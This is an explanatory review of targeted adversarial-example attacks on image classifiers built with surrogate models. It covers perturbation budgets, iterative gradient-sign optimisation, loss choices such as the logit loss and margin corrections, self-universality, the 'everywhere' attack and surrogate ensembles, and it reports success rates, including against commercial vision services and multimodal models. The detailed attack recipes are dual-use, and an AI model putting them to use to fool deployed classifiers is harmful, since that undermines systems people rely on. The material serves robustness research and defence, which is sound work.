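# Targeted adversarial examples made with surrogate models: the data and training they need within and across domains

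## Targeted attacks, surrogate models and data domains

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a very small, carefully computed change to a picture can make such a network mislabel it, even though the picture looks the same to a person. The change to the pixel values is called a perturbation, and the changed picture is called an adversarial example. Much of the later research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

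A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image. Without one, the attacker could simply replace the image with a photograph of the target class. The budget usually caps the change to each pixel value separately, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, give 16/255 as common practice. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1 for the network. A budget of 16/255 therefore allows a change of 16 on the file's scale, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. All 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image may change by this much at once. The change is about 6% of the scale and can be visible on a patch of clear sky, so "imperceptible", the usual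 word in the literature, slightly overstates how well it is hidden. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports targeted attacks at both 16/255 and 4/255, and describes the smaller budget as an overly strict stress test. Success rates are not comparable when the budgets differ.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and parameters, so they can compute gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel value moves the output in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the parameters. Some black-box attackers send the classifier many images and learn from its outputs, but this can take thousands of queries for one adversarial example, and the operator can limit the rate of requests.

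In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example without querying the victim model, the classifier whose parameters are hidden. They build it on a surrogate model, a network they can fully inspect, and then present it to the victim. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class, the label the attacker wants.) *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the attacker as having full access to one or more surrogates and making no queries to the victim while building the attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of malware that has to evade a detector its author can't probe.

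Transfer rates vary too widely for any single figure to be typical. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on an early contest, gives a range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the surrogate and target models, the dataset and other factors.

### The targeted objective

An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it returns the class the attacker chose beforehand. The two are the same for a classifier with two classes, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out. Of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 labels, 999 count as success for an untargeted attack and only one does for a targeted attack.

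Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, write the targeted attack as a constrained minimisation. With the surrogate marked explicitly, and with the usual cap on single pixel values, it reads:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\bigl(f_s(x+\delta),\,y_t\bigr)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the source image, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $x+\delta$ is the adversarial example. The perturbation is an array of the same size as $x$ that holds the change to each pixel value. The surrogate is $f_s$, and $f_s(x+\delta)$ is its output for the adversarial example. The loss $\ell$ decreases as this output moves towards the target class $y_t$. Several losses are in use, and the choice affects transfer. The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation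 budget, for instance 16/255. In practice the attacker also keeps every value of $x+\delta$ within the valid range for an image.

This formula does not include the victim model, $f_v$. The attacker succeeds if $f_v(x+\delta)=y_t$, but minimising the loss on $f_s$ does not guarantee this.

The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim assigns to $y_t$, but papers use different denominators. Wang, Yang and colleagues divide by all adversarial examples. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define their fooling rate over only the examples that fool the surrogate. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images, 800 reach the target class on the surrogate, and 200 of those 800 also reach it on the victim. The first convention gives 20% and the second 25%. The second isolates transfer more cleanly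 but hides failures on the surrogate, and it has no direct meaning when the surrogate lacks the target class.

### Why one named class is harder than any error

Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a dual objective, since the perturbation has to remove evidence for the true class and add evidence for the target class within the same small budget. Transfer usually fails on the second objective. Networks with different architectures have different class boundaries, and a perturbation can move an image across the surrogate's boundary using details that the victim does not share. This matters less for an untargeted attack, because an image that has lost the features of its true class will often be assigned to some wrong class. A targeted attack needs features that both networks associate with the target class.

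Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, measured untargeted and targeted success on the same perturbed images. For each pair of ImageNet models, they took 15,000 validation images that both models classified correctly, drew five random target labels for each image, and ran 75,000 targeted attacks at 16/255. A standard attack on the final output of a ResNet-50 surrogate made a DenseNet-121 victim misclassify 44.7% of the images but assign the target label to only 3.0%. They also estimated how much the perturbation had raised the probability of the target class at each layer of the two networks. The rise was large in the surrogate but confined to the last few layers, and there was very little rise at any layer of the victim.

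Their own method also perturbs the surrogate's internal features. A version that used only five internal layers produced 94.2% errors and 38.6% targeted success on the same DenseNet-121. Adding a term that rewards the target class at the surrogate's final output lowered errors to 90.9% but raised targeted success to 57.9%. Evidently, a perturbation can improve on either half of the dual objective, leaving the original class or reaching the target class, without improving on the other.

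More recent figures show the same gap, and how far good methods can narrow it. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, one attack reaches the target class every time on its ResNet-50 surrogate but only 0.9% of the time on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. The best attack in the same comparison, also made with a single ResNet-50, reaches 84.3% on Swin, another transformer. The 2020 cybersecurity survey's statement that targeted examples "rarely transfer with their target labels" was fair for the early attacks it drew on but no longer holds for the strongest ones, at least between undefended models that share a training set.

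### Four places where data enter

That last condition matters a good deal, because attackers who cannot see the victim model's parameters may still have much of what was used to train it. An attack can use data at four separate points.

The surrogate's training set is the easiest to overlook, because most researchers download a pretrained surrogate and never handle the images it was trained on. Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker as having no data of their own but still benefiting from any overlap between the surrogate's training data and the victim's. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, object that the usual test, from one pretrained ImageNet model to another, assumes the attacker has the victim's exact dataset, and that this has probably made estimates of transfer too optimistic. In a neighbouring field, *What Makes Adversarial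 Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors. It reports that transfer rose when two detectors shared training or pretraining data, and also when they shared a backbone, the main body of the network. The strength of each effect depended on the attack. Transfer also occurred between detectors that were not closely matched, so hiding the training data does not by itself make a model safe.

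Source images are the images the attacker perturbs. An attacker who trains a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation in one forward pass, also needs source images for training, often tens of thousands.

Some methods also require examples of the target class. Wang, Yang and colleagues collected 1,300 photographs for each of three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog) and trained their generator to make perturbed images resemble them. An attack that instead uses the surrogate's output for "goose" needs no goose photographs at the time of the attack, but only because the surrogate was already trained on many of them.

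The attacker also has to know that the victim has the target class, such as "goose", and needs a surrogate with the same class or one close enough to substitute for it. In their 2020 paper, Inkawhich and colleagues built two 15-class datasets from ImageNet that shared ten class names but no training images. "Bird" consisted of bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies in one dataset, and of house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels in the other. In 2021 they removed the shared names as well, so that an attacker whose surrogate had no "spider" class had to aim at a substitute, or proxy class, such as "beetle". To find good proxy classes, they passed images from the surrogate's training distribution through the victim and noted which labels it returned, which takes a limited number of queries before the attack begins.

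"Cross-domain" can refer to a mismatch at any of these points, and papers that use this or a similar term differ on which one. The table compares the 2021 experiments of Inkawhich and colleagues, the cross-domain experiment of Wang, Yang and colleagues, and the attack in *CDTA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023). *CDTA* trains a surrogate on ImageNet, for example, and uses it to attack classifiers of flowers, birds, food or comic books.

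| | Surrogate's training set | Source images | Examples of the target class | Label names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Another dataset | From the victim's domain | None, as the attack is untargeted | Not needed |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Paintings, by the paper's account | Paintings | 1,300 ImageNet photographs per class | Known |
| Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) | Other classes, other images | From the victim's domain | Images of a proxy class | Known, but mostly or wholly absent from the surrogate |

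Li and colleagues perturb images from the victim's domain, using a surrogate trained on a different domain. Wang, Yang and colleagues perturb images from outside the victim's domain, but they still train their generator on ImageNet, the dataset used to train the victim. Researchers disagree about how much of the victim's data a cross-domain attack may use, so a cross-domain success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four columns changed.

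### Three access scenarios

Li and colleagues sort black-box attacks by how much the attacker knows about the victim's data. In their *cross-architecture* scenario, the attacker lacks the victim's architecture, parameters and gradients but can train a surrogate on the same dataset, and so in effect has both the training data and the list of labels. Most published transfer attacks fall into this category. In the *relaxed cross-domain* scenario, the attacker has only a small portion of the training data or labels. In the *strict cross-domain* scenario, the attacker knows nothing about the victim, not even its label space.

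The strict definition suits their own attack, which is untargeted and needs only to disrupt recognition of whatever the picture contains. A targeted attack cannot fully satisfy it, because an attacker who knows none of the victim's classes cannot choose a target. A workable version for targeted attacks lets the attacker know the target class's name but requires that neither the surrogate nor any other trained part of the attack has used the victim's training data. By that standard, the generator trained on paintings and ImageNet geese is not strictly cross-domain, regardless of how the surrogate was trained.

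Suya and colleagues instead grade the attacker's data separately by quality and quantity. Quality is how much its images or labels overlap with the victim's data (not at all, partially or completely), and quantity is whether there is enough to train a useful model. Among the 164 attacks they surveyed, they found none that assumed plentiful data with partial or no overlap. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because an attacker can rarely sample from a company's private training set but can easily gather many roughly similar pictures from the internet.

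### The chance baseline

A targeted success rate also needs a baseline, because it can be above zero even when the perturbation does nothing. Suppose a victim with $K$ classes and accuracy $a$ is tested on equally many images of each class, and the perturbation has no effect. The victim correctly assigns a share $a/K$ of all images to the target class. If its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes, it also assigns a share $(1-a)/K$ of all images to the target class by mistake. The total is $1/K$, regardless of the victim's accuracy.

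Careful experimenters leave out images that already belong to the target class. Only the stray mistakes remain then, and the rate falls to $(1-a)/(K-1)$.

| Classes in the victim | Do-nothing rate, all images | Do-nothing rate without target-class images, victim 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the test set includes the target class, a reported success rate of 12% is barely above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, but 120 times chance with 1,000. If the experimenters exclude the target class and, as Inkawhich and colleagues do in both papers, keep only images that the victim model classifies correctly before the attack, a perturbation without effect scores exactly zero.

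Even with those filters, a perturbation that only causes errors in the victim model will sometimes produce the target class by chance. If errors were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the 44.7% error rate on DenseNet-121 would give about 0.04% targeted success (44.7/999). The measured rate was 3.0%, about 67 times that. In the 2020 experiment, which used two 15-class datasets with no training images in common, the same output-layer attack caused a 37.8% error rate and 11.7% targeted success. That success rate is much higher than 3.0%, but only about four times the 2.7% that evenly spread errors would give.

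The do-nothing rate, the share of unperturbed images that already receive the target label, is harder to calculate when the source images come from another domain. A painting, for example, may have no correct ImageNet label for the experimenter to filter on. The victim still gives each painting exactly one label, so the rate averaged over all $K$ possible target classes is $1/K$. The rate for a particular class can be much higher or lower, since the victim may assign many unfamiliar pictures to a few labels. Experimenters can measure and report it with little compute by running the unperturbed source images through the victim.

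## Optimising one image at a time against a surrogate

The most direct way to build a targeted adversarial example is to adjust the pixels of one source image repeatedly until the surrogate classifies it as the target class. Most such attacks derive from the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio introduced in 2016. The basic method trains no model and uses no images other than the source.

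### The basic loop

The perturbation starts at zero. In each iteration, the attacker runs the perturbed image through the surrogate (the forward pass) and computes a loss that is low when the surrogate favours the target class. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of this loss with respect to every pixel value. Networks learn by the same procedure, except that training changes the network's parameters and leaves the image alone, while the attack does the reverse. The attacker moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result to the perturbation budget. In the notation used above, with $\alpha$ for the step size, one iteration is:

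$$\delta_{i+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Bigl(\delta_i-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_s(x+\delta_i),\,y_t)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient. If the gradient for a red value of 120 is positive, raising the value would raise the loss, so the attacker lowers it. With a step size of 2, it falls to 118 whatever the gradient's size. Most experiments described below use this step size and a budget of 16, both on the 0 to 255 scale, so a value can reach its limit in eight iterations. Clipping then holds it at 104 until its gradient changes sign. Because many values reach their limits, much of a long attack consists of changing which values are raised and which are lowered.

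Optimising one image at a time nearly always works against the surrogate itself, given enough iterations. The winners of the 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* explained that the resulting image often fails against other networks because the optimisation follows the surrogate's gradient greedily and so overfits to the surrogate.

### Momentum, smoothing and random inputs

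Attackers commonly make three changes to the gradient to reduce this overfitting. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, write the combination as a single update, which replaces the raw gradient in the loop above:

$$g_{i+1}=\mu\,g_i+\frac{k*\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\bigl(f_s(T(x+\delta_i)),\,y_t\bigr)}{\bigl\lVert k*\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\bigl(f_s(T(x+\delta_i)),\,y_t\bigr)\bigr\rVert_1}$$

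The momentum term $\mu\,g_i$ carries over a share $\mu$ of the gradient accumulated in earlier iterations, so that one unusual gradient does not reverse the direction of the update. The division scales each new gradient to the same total size before it is added.

The kernel $k$ smooths the gradient by blending its value at each pixel with those at neighbouring pixels. This approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image, but requires computing only one gradient. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of every pixel is less likely to work on a network that processes the image differently.

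$T$ is a random input transformation. In each iteration it resizes the perturbed image by a random amount and pads it back to a fixed size, with some probability of leaving it unchanged. The perturbation then has to work for many versions of the image. (The second-placed defence in the 2017 contest used the same operation for the opposite purpose, resizing and padding incoming images to break up perturbations.)

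Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that random inputs produced substantial targeted transfer on their own, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. Using all three changes worked best. They suggest that momentum can steady the optimisation but can't make the gradient point more accurately towards a particular class. Random inputs may help more than smoothing because they vary from one iteration to the next, whereas the smoothing kernel stays fixed.

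### The 2017 competition and the number of iterations

Three of the best targeted teams in the 2017 competition reported that targeted examples barely transferred. The winners observed no transfer, so they optimised against several commonly used public models, for 20 or 40 iterations depending on the budget. The third-placed team ran 10 iterations on single surrogates and found hit rates close to zero on other networks. The winning targeted entry scored 0.40 out of 1, against 0.78 for the winning untargeted entry. Every targeted attack failed to make at least one defence output the target class for any image.

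Sangxia Huang, who came second, tried random image transformations but dropped them because they severely reduced targeted success, even on the surrogates. Zhao and colleagues later found the opposite. Huang used a different family of transformations (small changes of perspective), but a short run may also help explain the difference, since a perturbation takes longer to fit many versions of an image than one.

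Zhao and colleagues argued that researchers had been stopping targeted attacks too early. Researchers usually ran them for 20 iterations or fewer, a limit carried over from untargeted attacks, which converge within a few iterations. Targeted attacks converge much more slowly, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a real attacker has no reason to stop at 20. The limit could also change which method looked better. In one test, with several surrogates similar to the victim, a loss called Po+Trip had a higher success rate than the standard cross-entropy loss after 20 iterations (56.8% against 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%).

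The competition's time limit does not fully explain the short runs either. Teams had 500 seconds for 100 images, or five seconds each, and Zhao and colleagues later ran 300 iterations on one surrogate in about three seconds per image. However, the hardware may have differed, and the teams were attacking several networks at once.

More iterations do very little on their own. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports targeted success from a ResNet-50 surrogate to an Inception-v3 victim after 10, 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations, testing each technique separately. Success never exceeded 0.2% with the plain loop or with momentum. With random resizing and padding, it rose from 0.2% after 10 iterations to 1.2% after 100 and 1.5% after 400. With Admix, which blends other photographs into the input, it rose from 1.4% to 5.7% and then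 stayed at about that level. The finding of Zhao and colleagues therefore seems to apply to attacks with randomised inputs. Without randomisation, a longer run mostly fits the surrogate more closely.

Extra iterations also stop helping after a certain point. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 100 to 500 iterations against six commercial models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4. Mean success rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and returned to 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the difference between 300 and 500 iterations is only six attacks out of 600, so the results look more like a plateau than a peak. These attacks target a chosen image instead of a class from a fixed list, so the percentages are not comparable with those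 for ImageNet classifiers.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

Whether a long run pays off also depends on the loss. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \ell_{CE}=-\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{CE}}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1$$

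The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit is -0.5 when the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.5, but only -0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The optimisation reaches such probabilities quickly, and the gradient is then too small to raise the target logit much further, although fooling a victim model with different class boundaries may require a much higher one.

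Zhao and colleagues proposed removing the softmax and using the target logit directly:

$$\ell_{logit}=-z_t,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{logit}}{\partial z_t}=-1$$

The gradient is now -1 however confident the surrogate becomes, so the attack keeps increasing the target logit for as long as it runs.

The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because the momentum formula rescales the gradient in every iteration and the sign step discards its size. Multiplying all the gradients by 0.01 would leave the perturbation unchanged, unless they became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so something about their direction must matter as well.

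Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, give a derivation that shows what it is. Let $\phi$ be the vector of features that enters the surrogate's last layer, and $w_i$ the weights that the layer uses to compute the logit of class $i$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the features is:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{CE}}{\partial \phi}=-\sum_{i\neq t}p_i\,(w_t-w_i)=-(1-p_t)\Bigl(w_t-\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\,w_i\Bigr)$$

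The sign step removes the shrinking factor $1-p_t$. The remaining direction points towards the target class and away from a weighted average of its rivals, with most of the weight on the few strongest. Much of a cross-entropy attack therefore goes into lowering the scores of two or three classes that happen to be close rivals on the surrogate. Another network may have different close rivals.

Weng and colleagues plotted logits for 50 adversarial examples on ResNet-50, and the curves fit this account. Under cross-entropy, the logits of the target class and its closest competing classes all rose steeply in the first few iterations. The gap between them then stopped growing, and the logits fell together. Under the logit loss, the target logit and the gap both kept growing, although the competing classes' logits rose too.

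### Correcting the logit margin

Weng and colleagues call that gap the logit margin and try to keep it growing. With only two classes, a margin of 6 already gives the target a probability of 0.998. Their simplest correction divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T=5$, the margin must reach 30 to give the same probability. The division also spreads the weight in the formula above over many more rival classes.

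At a very high temperature, all classes count about equally and their weight vectors roughly cancel out. This leaves only $w_t$, the direction the logit loss follows. In experiments from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy with $T=100$ performed about as well as the logit loss, succeeding on 72.3% of images compared with 71.8%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cut success to 19.5%, while $T=5$ gave 77.8%.

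The best temperature differs between surrogates, so a second correction divides the logits by the current gap between the top two. Once the target class ranks first, this keeps its rescaled probability below $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the loss cannot saturate. A third correction replaces cross-entropy with the angle between the image's features and the weights of the target class.

Weng and colleagues tested all of these on the 1,000 development images from the 2017 competition, which are now the standard test set for this kind of attack. They used a budget of 16 with momentum, smoothing and random inputs, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the targeted success rate in percent after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

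| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Temperature 5 | Margin correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.0 / 40.2 / 42.7 | 31.4 / 64.0 / 71.8 | 33.3 / 69.9 / 77.8 | 33.3 / 65.8 / 76.5 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 12.3 / 17.2 / 18.4 | 17.4 / 38.6 / 43.5 | 19.3 / 43.4 / 47.5 | 18.8 / 42.8 / 47.2 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.3 / 4.1 / 4.6 | 3.1 / 8.6 / 10.9 | 3.1 / 9.4 / 12.2 | 3.0 / 9.5 / 12.2 |
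| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 3.5 / 12.0 / 13.9 | 3.3 / 7.6 / 7.8 | 3.5 / 12.5 / 14.5 |
| VGG-16 → Inception-v3 | 0 / 0 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 1.0 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 1.1 / 1.3 |

With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the four losses perform almost equally after 20 iterations, but after 300 the logit loss is far ahead of cross-entropy, and the corrections add a few more points. Longer runs and better losses do not make up for a poorly matched surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate for Inception-v3, the best loss in the table reaches the target class for 13 images in 1,000.

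The two groups disagree about whether the attacker should suppress rival classes. Zhao and colleagues compared the logit loss with an older one that also pushes down the strongest competing class, and found the older loss consistently worse. They concluded that suppression is unnecessary and may interfere with raising the target logit. Weng and colleagues favour suppression, and their corrections beat the logit loss when the surrogate is ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. With VGG-16, however, a temperature of 5 roughly halves success compared with the logit loss, and the angle correction nearly eliminates it. Suppression seems to help only when it is spread across enough rival classes, and how many is enough depends on the surrogate.

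The choice of target class also changes the ranking of the methods. The easiest target is the class that the classifier ranks second for the unperturbed image, and the hardest is the one it ranks last. Weng and colleagues measured success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 for both. Between the second-ranked class and the last, the success rate fell from 83.7% to 52.4% with the logit loss, from 89.0% to 62.5% with a temperature of 10, and from 87.4% to 23.0% with the margin correction, which they recommend as the general choice. Zhao and colleagues had run a similar test earlier. For the last-ranked class, the two papers report similar success rates with the logit loss (52.8% and 52.4%) but quite different ones with cross-entropy (25.1% and 7.0%), so small differences in comparisons with cross-entropy deserve some caution.

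### Self-universality

A better loss strengthens the evidence for the target class, but the perturbation can still depend on details of one photograph. Wei and colleagues started from an observation about universal perturbations, which push many different images into the same class. They made a perturbation for one image, added it to all the other test images, and counted how many the surrogate assigned to the target class. The count was higher for perturbations made with momentum, smoothing and random inputs than for those from the plain loop, and the former also transfer better to other networks. This comparison of two attacks is weak evidence of a general link between universality and transfer, because random inputs could be improving each independently.

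Optimising over many images would require extra data, so Wei and colleagues take the variety from within the source image. In each iteration they crop a random region that covers a tenth of the picture, enlarge it to full size, and add the same full-size perturbation to both the crop and the whole image. The attack minimises the target-class loss on both. It also rewards similarity between the features that the two inputs produce at an intermediate layer of the surrogate:

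$$\ell\bigl(f_s(x+\delta),y_t\bigr)+\ell\bigl(f_s(\hat{x}+\delta),y_t\bigr)-\lambda\,\cos\bigl(h(x+\delta),\,h(\hat{x}+\delta)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the enlarged crop, $h$ gives the intermediate features, and $\lambda$ is a weight set to 0.001. The two inputs show different content and share only the perturbation, so their features can become similar only if the perturbation dominates both.

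The feature term accounts for most of the gain. Averaged over all the pairs of networks tested, cross-entropy alone succeeded on 9.8% of images, adding the crops raised this to 10.9%, and adding the feature term raised it to 15.6%. The gain also takes many iterations to appear. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, self-universality with cross-entropy succeeded on 2.6% of images after 20 iterations, against 12.9% for cross-entropy alone, but after 300 iterations it succeeded on 39.4%, against 18.4%. With the logit loss, the gain at 300 iterations was smaller, from 43.7% to 50.2%.

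### The everywhere attack

In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) attribute many failures to the surrogate and the target model relying on different parts of the image. They used a VGG-16 surrogate to make an adversarial example meant to be classified as a marmoset, then used Grad-CAM to map which regions contributed most to each model's marmoset score. The surrogate's score came mainly from the lower part of a flower crown in the picture. ResNet-50's score depended on the lower right of the image, where the perturbation had added little of use, and the attack failed.

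An attacker can't find out in advance which region the victim will rely on. Zeng and colleagues therefore try to put evidence for the target class in all of them. In each iteration, the attack works as follows:

1. It divides the perturbed image into a grid of 4 by 4 blocks and picks nine of the 16 at random.
2. It turns each chosen block into a separate image by filling everything outside the block with the dataset's average colour.
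3. It computes the target-class loss on these nine images and on the whole image together, and updates the perturbation with the combined gradient.

Zeng and colleagues' method resembles self-universality, but it crops the image after adding the perturbation, so each piece of the perturbation has to work alone. For self-universality, Wei and colleagues crop the clean image and keep the perturbation whole, so that it has to work over varied content.

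To check the explanation, they used 200 images to measure the share of the victim's most important region that the surrogate's also covered. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the share rose from 0.378 with cross-entropy to 0.645 with the everywhere version. The next table gives the targeted success rate in percent after 200 iterations, averaged over four victims: the three other convolutional networks and Swin, a transformer. Clean feature mixup, the stronger of the two baselines, blends internal features from other images in the same batch into those of the attacked image, so unlike the other methods it needs a few extra images.

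| Surrogate | Logit loss | Logit loss + everywhere | Clean feature mixup | Clean feature mixup + everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 49.7 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 38.5 | 51.6 | 61.4 |
| VGG-16 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 26.8 |

The everywhere scheme raises success in every row, by the largest factor where transfer was worst. But clean feature mixup alone beats the logit loss with the everywhere scheme for all four surrogates. Transformers also remain difficult to attack even with the scheme, which raised the logit loss's success rate from 2.7% to 9.2% when transferring from ResNet-50 to a standard vision transformer.

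Both versions ran for 200 iterations, but the everywhere version passed ten images through the surrogate in each iteration, so it used roughly ten times the computation. The extra computation may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because baselines usually level off in longer runs.

Improvements measured against cross-entropy tend to look larger than they are. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, the everywhere scheme raised the success rate of cross-entropy from 11.3% to 50.6%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), which fine-tunes a finished adversarial example and averages along the way, raised the same baseline to 50.3%. That two quite different techniques reached nearly the same figure suggests that each was largely making up for a weak loss. Zeng and colleagues themselves observe that weaker baselines gain more. Results on top of the logit loss or clean feature mixup are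 a better guide to what a new technique contributes.

Some of these attacks also work against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system that returns up to ten labels for an image. Researchers count a success if the target class, or one close to it in meaning, appears anywhere on the list. Zhao and colleagues succeeded on 18 of 100 images using the logit loss and four surrogates together. Zeng and colleagues used a single surrogate trained to resist adversarial examples, and adding the everywhere scheme to clean feature mixup raised the number of successes from 26 to 47 in 100. This criterion is looser than the usual requirement that the target class come first, so the figures somewhat overstate the attacks' success.

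### The cost per image

An attacker using these methods can switch to a new target class without training anything and, in most cases, without collecting photographs of that class. Switching from "goose" to "French bulldog" means changing one index in the loss. The attacker must then run a separate optimisation for each combination of source image and target class.

Zhao and colleagues report about three seconds per image for 300 iterations, in batches of 20 on an Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. Wei and colleagues report 2.3 seconds per image for self-universality, which needs two forward passes per iteration, and 2.6 seconds for a rival method that renders the image onto three-dimensional objects. At three seconds each, 1,000 images take 50 minutes and 50,000 take about 42 hours. Making an adversarial example for each of the 999 wrong ImageNet classes from each of 1,000 images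 would take around 35 days on one such GPU. The time is trivial for a handful of images, but for very large numbers a generator becomes attractive because, once trained, it needs only one forward pass per image.

Attackers can avoid some of the repetition by reusing a perturbation. For each target class, Zhao and colleagues ran the logit attack on a plain grey image for 300 iterations and added the resulting perturbation to all 1,000 test images. Averaged over all 1,000 classes, it pushed 65.9% of the images into the target class on VGG-16 but 22.8% on ResNet-50. These rates were measured on the network used to make the perturbation, so they don't measure transfer, but they show that one optimisation without photographs can produce a perturbation that works on many images.

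The photographs went into training the surrogate instead. Every loss described here needs the surrogate to have an output for the target class. The logit loss raises the target logit $z_t$, cross-entropy uses the target probability $p_t$, and the angle correction uses the target weights $w_t$. Without that output, these quantities don't exist and the attacker has to use a proxy class.

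## Choosing and training the surrogate model

As the results with VGG-16 showed, even the best loss achieves little on a poorly matched surrogate. A short calculation shows what an attacker needs from one. For a small perturbation, the victim's loss for the target class changes by roughly:

$$\ell\bigl(f_v(x+\delta),y_t\bigr)-\ell\bigl(f_v(x),y_t\bigr)\approx\nabla_x\,\ell\bigl(f_v(x),y_t\bigr)\cdot\delta$$

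A one-step attack moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of the surrogate's gradient. At each pixel value, this lowers the victim's loss if the two gradients have the same sign and raises it if they don't. Suppose, for simplicity, that the victim's gradient is equally large at every pixel value. If the signs agree at 60% of the pixel values, the perturbation has 60% − 40% = 20% of the effect of one computed on the victim itself. If they agree at only half, it has no effect.

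The approximation also has to hold over the whole perturbation budget, so the gradient must change little between the source image and the adversarial example. Researchers call a network with this property smooth. If the surrogate is not smooth, its gradient at one point may be peculiar to that point, and following it produces a perturbation that doesn't work on other models.

### Several surrogates at once

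An attacker rarely knows which surrogate's gradients agree best with the victim's, and an ensemble avoids having to choose. Yanpei Liu and colleagues proposed ensembles for targeted attacks in 2017, after finding that examples made on one ImageNet network almost never kept their target class on another. They raised a weighted average of the target-class probabilities of $n$ surrogates:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\log\sum_{k=1}^{n}a_k\,p_t^{(k)}(x+\delta)$$

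Here $p_t^{(k)}$ is the probability that surrogate $k$ assigns to the target class, and the weights $a_k$ sum to one. A network outside the ensemble classified a far larger share of these examples as the target class.

Other attacks average the logits or the losses, and the choice matters when the surrogates disagree. Suppose one of two surrogates gives the target class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Averaging the two surrogates' losses instead gives 2.3. Nearly all of that comes from the surrogate that the attack has not yet fooled, so the next steps work mainly toward fooling that surrogate.

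Averaging the surrogates' gradients works because it keeps the components they share and shrinks those that differ. If the differing components were independent, averaging over $n$ surrogates would shrink them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so four surrogates would halve them and sixteen would halve them again. The gains should therefore diminish as the ensemble grows, and sooner if the surrogates are similar.

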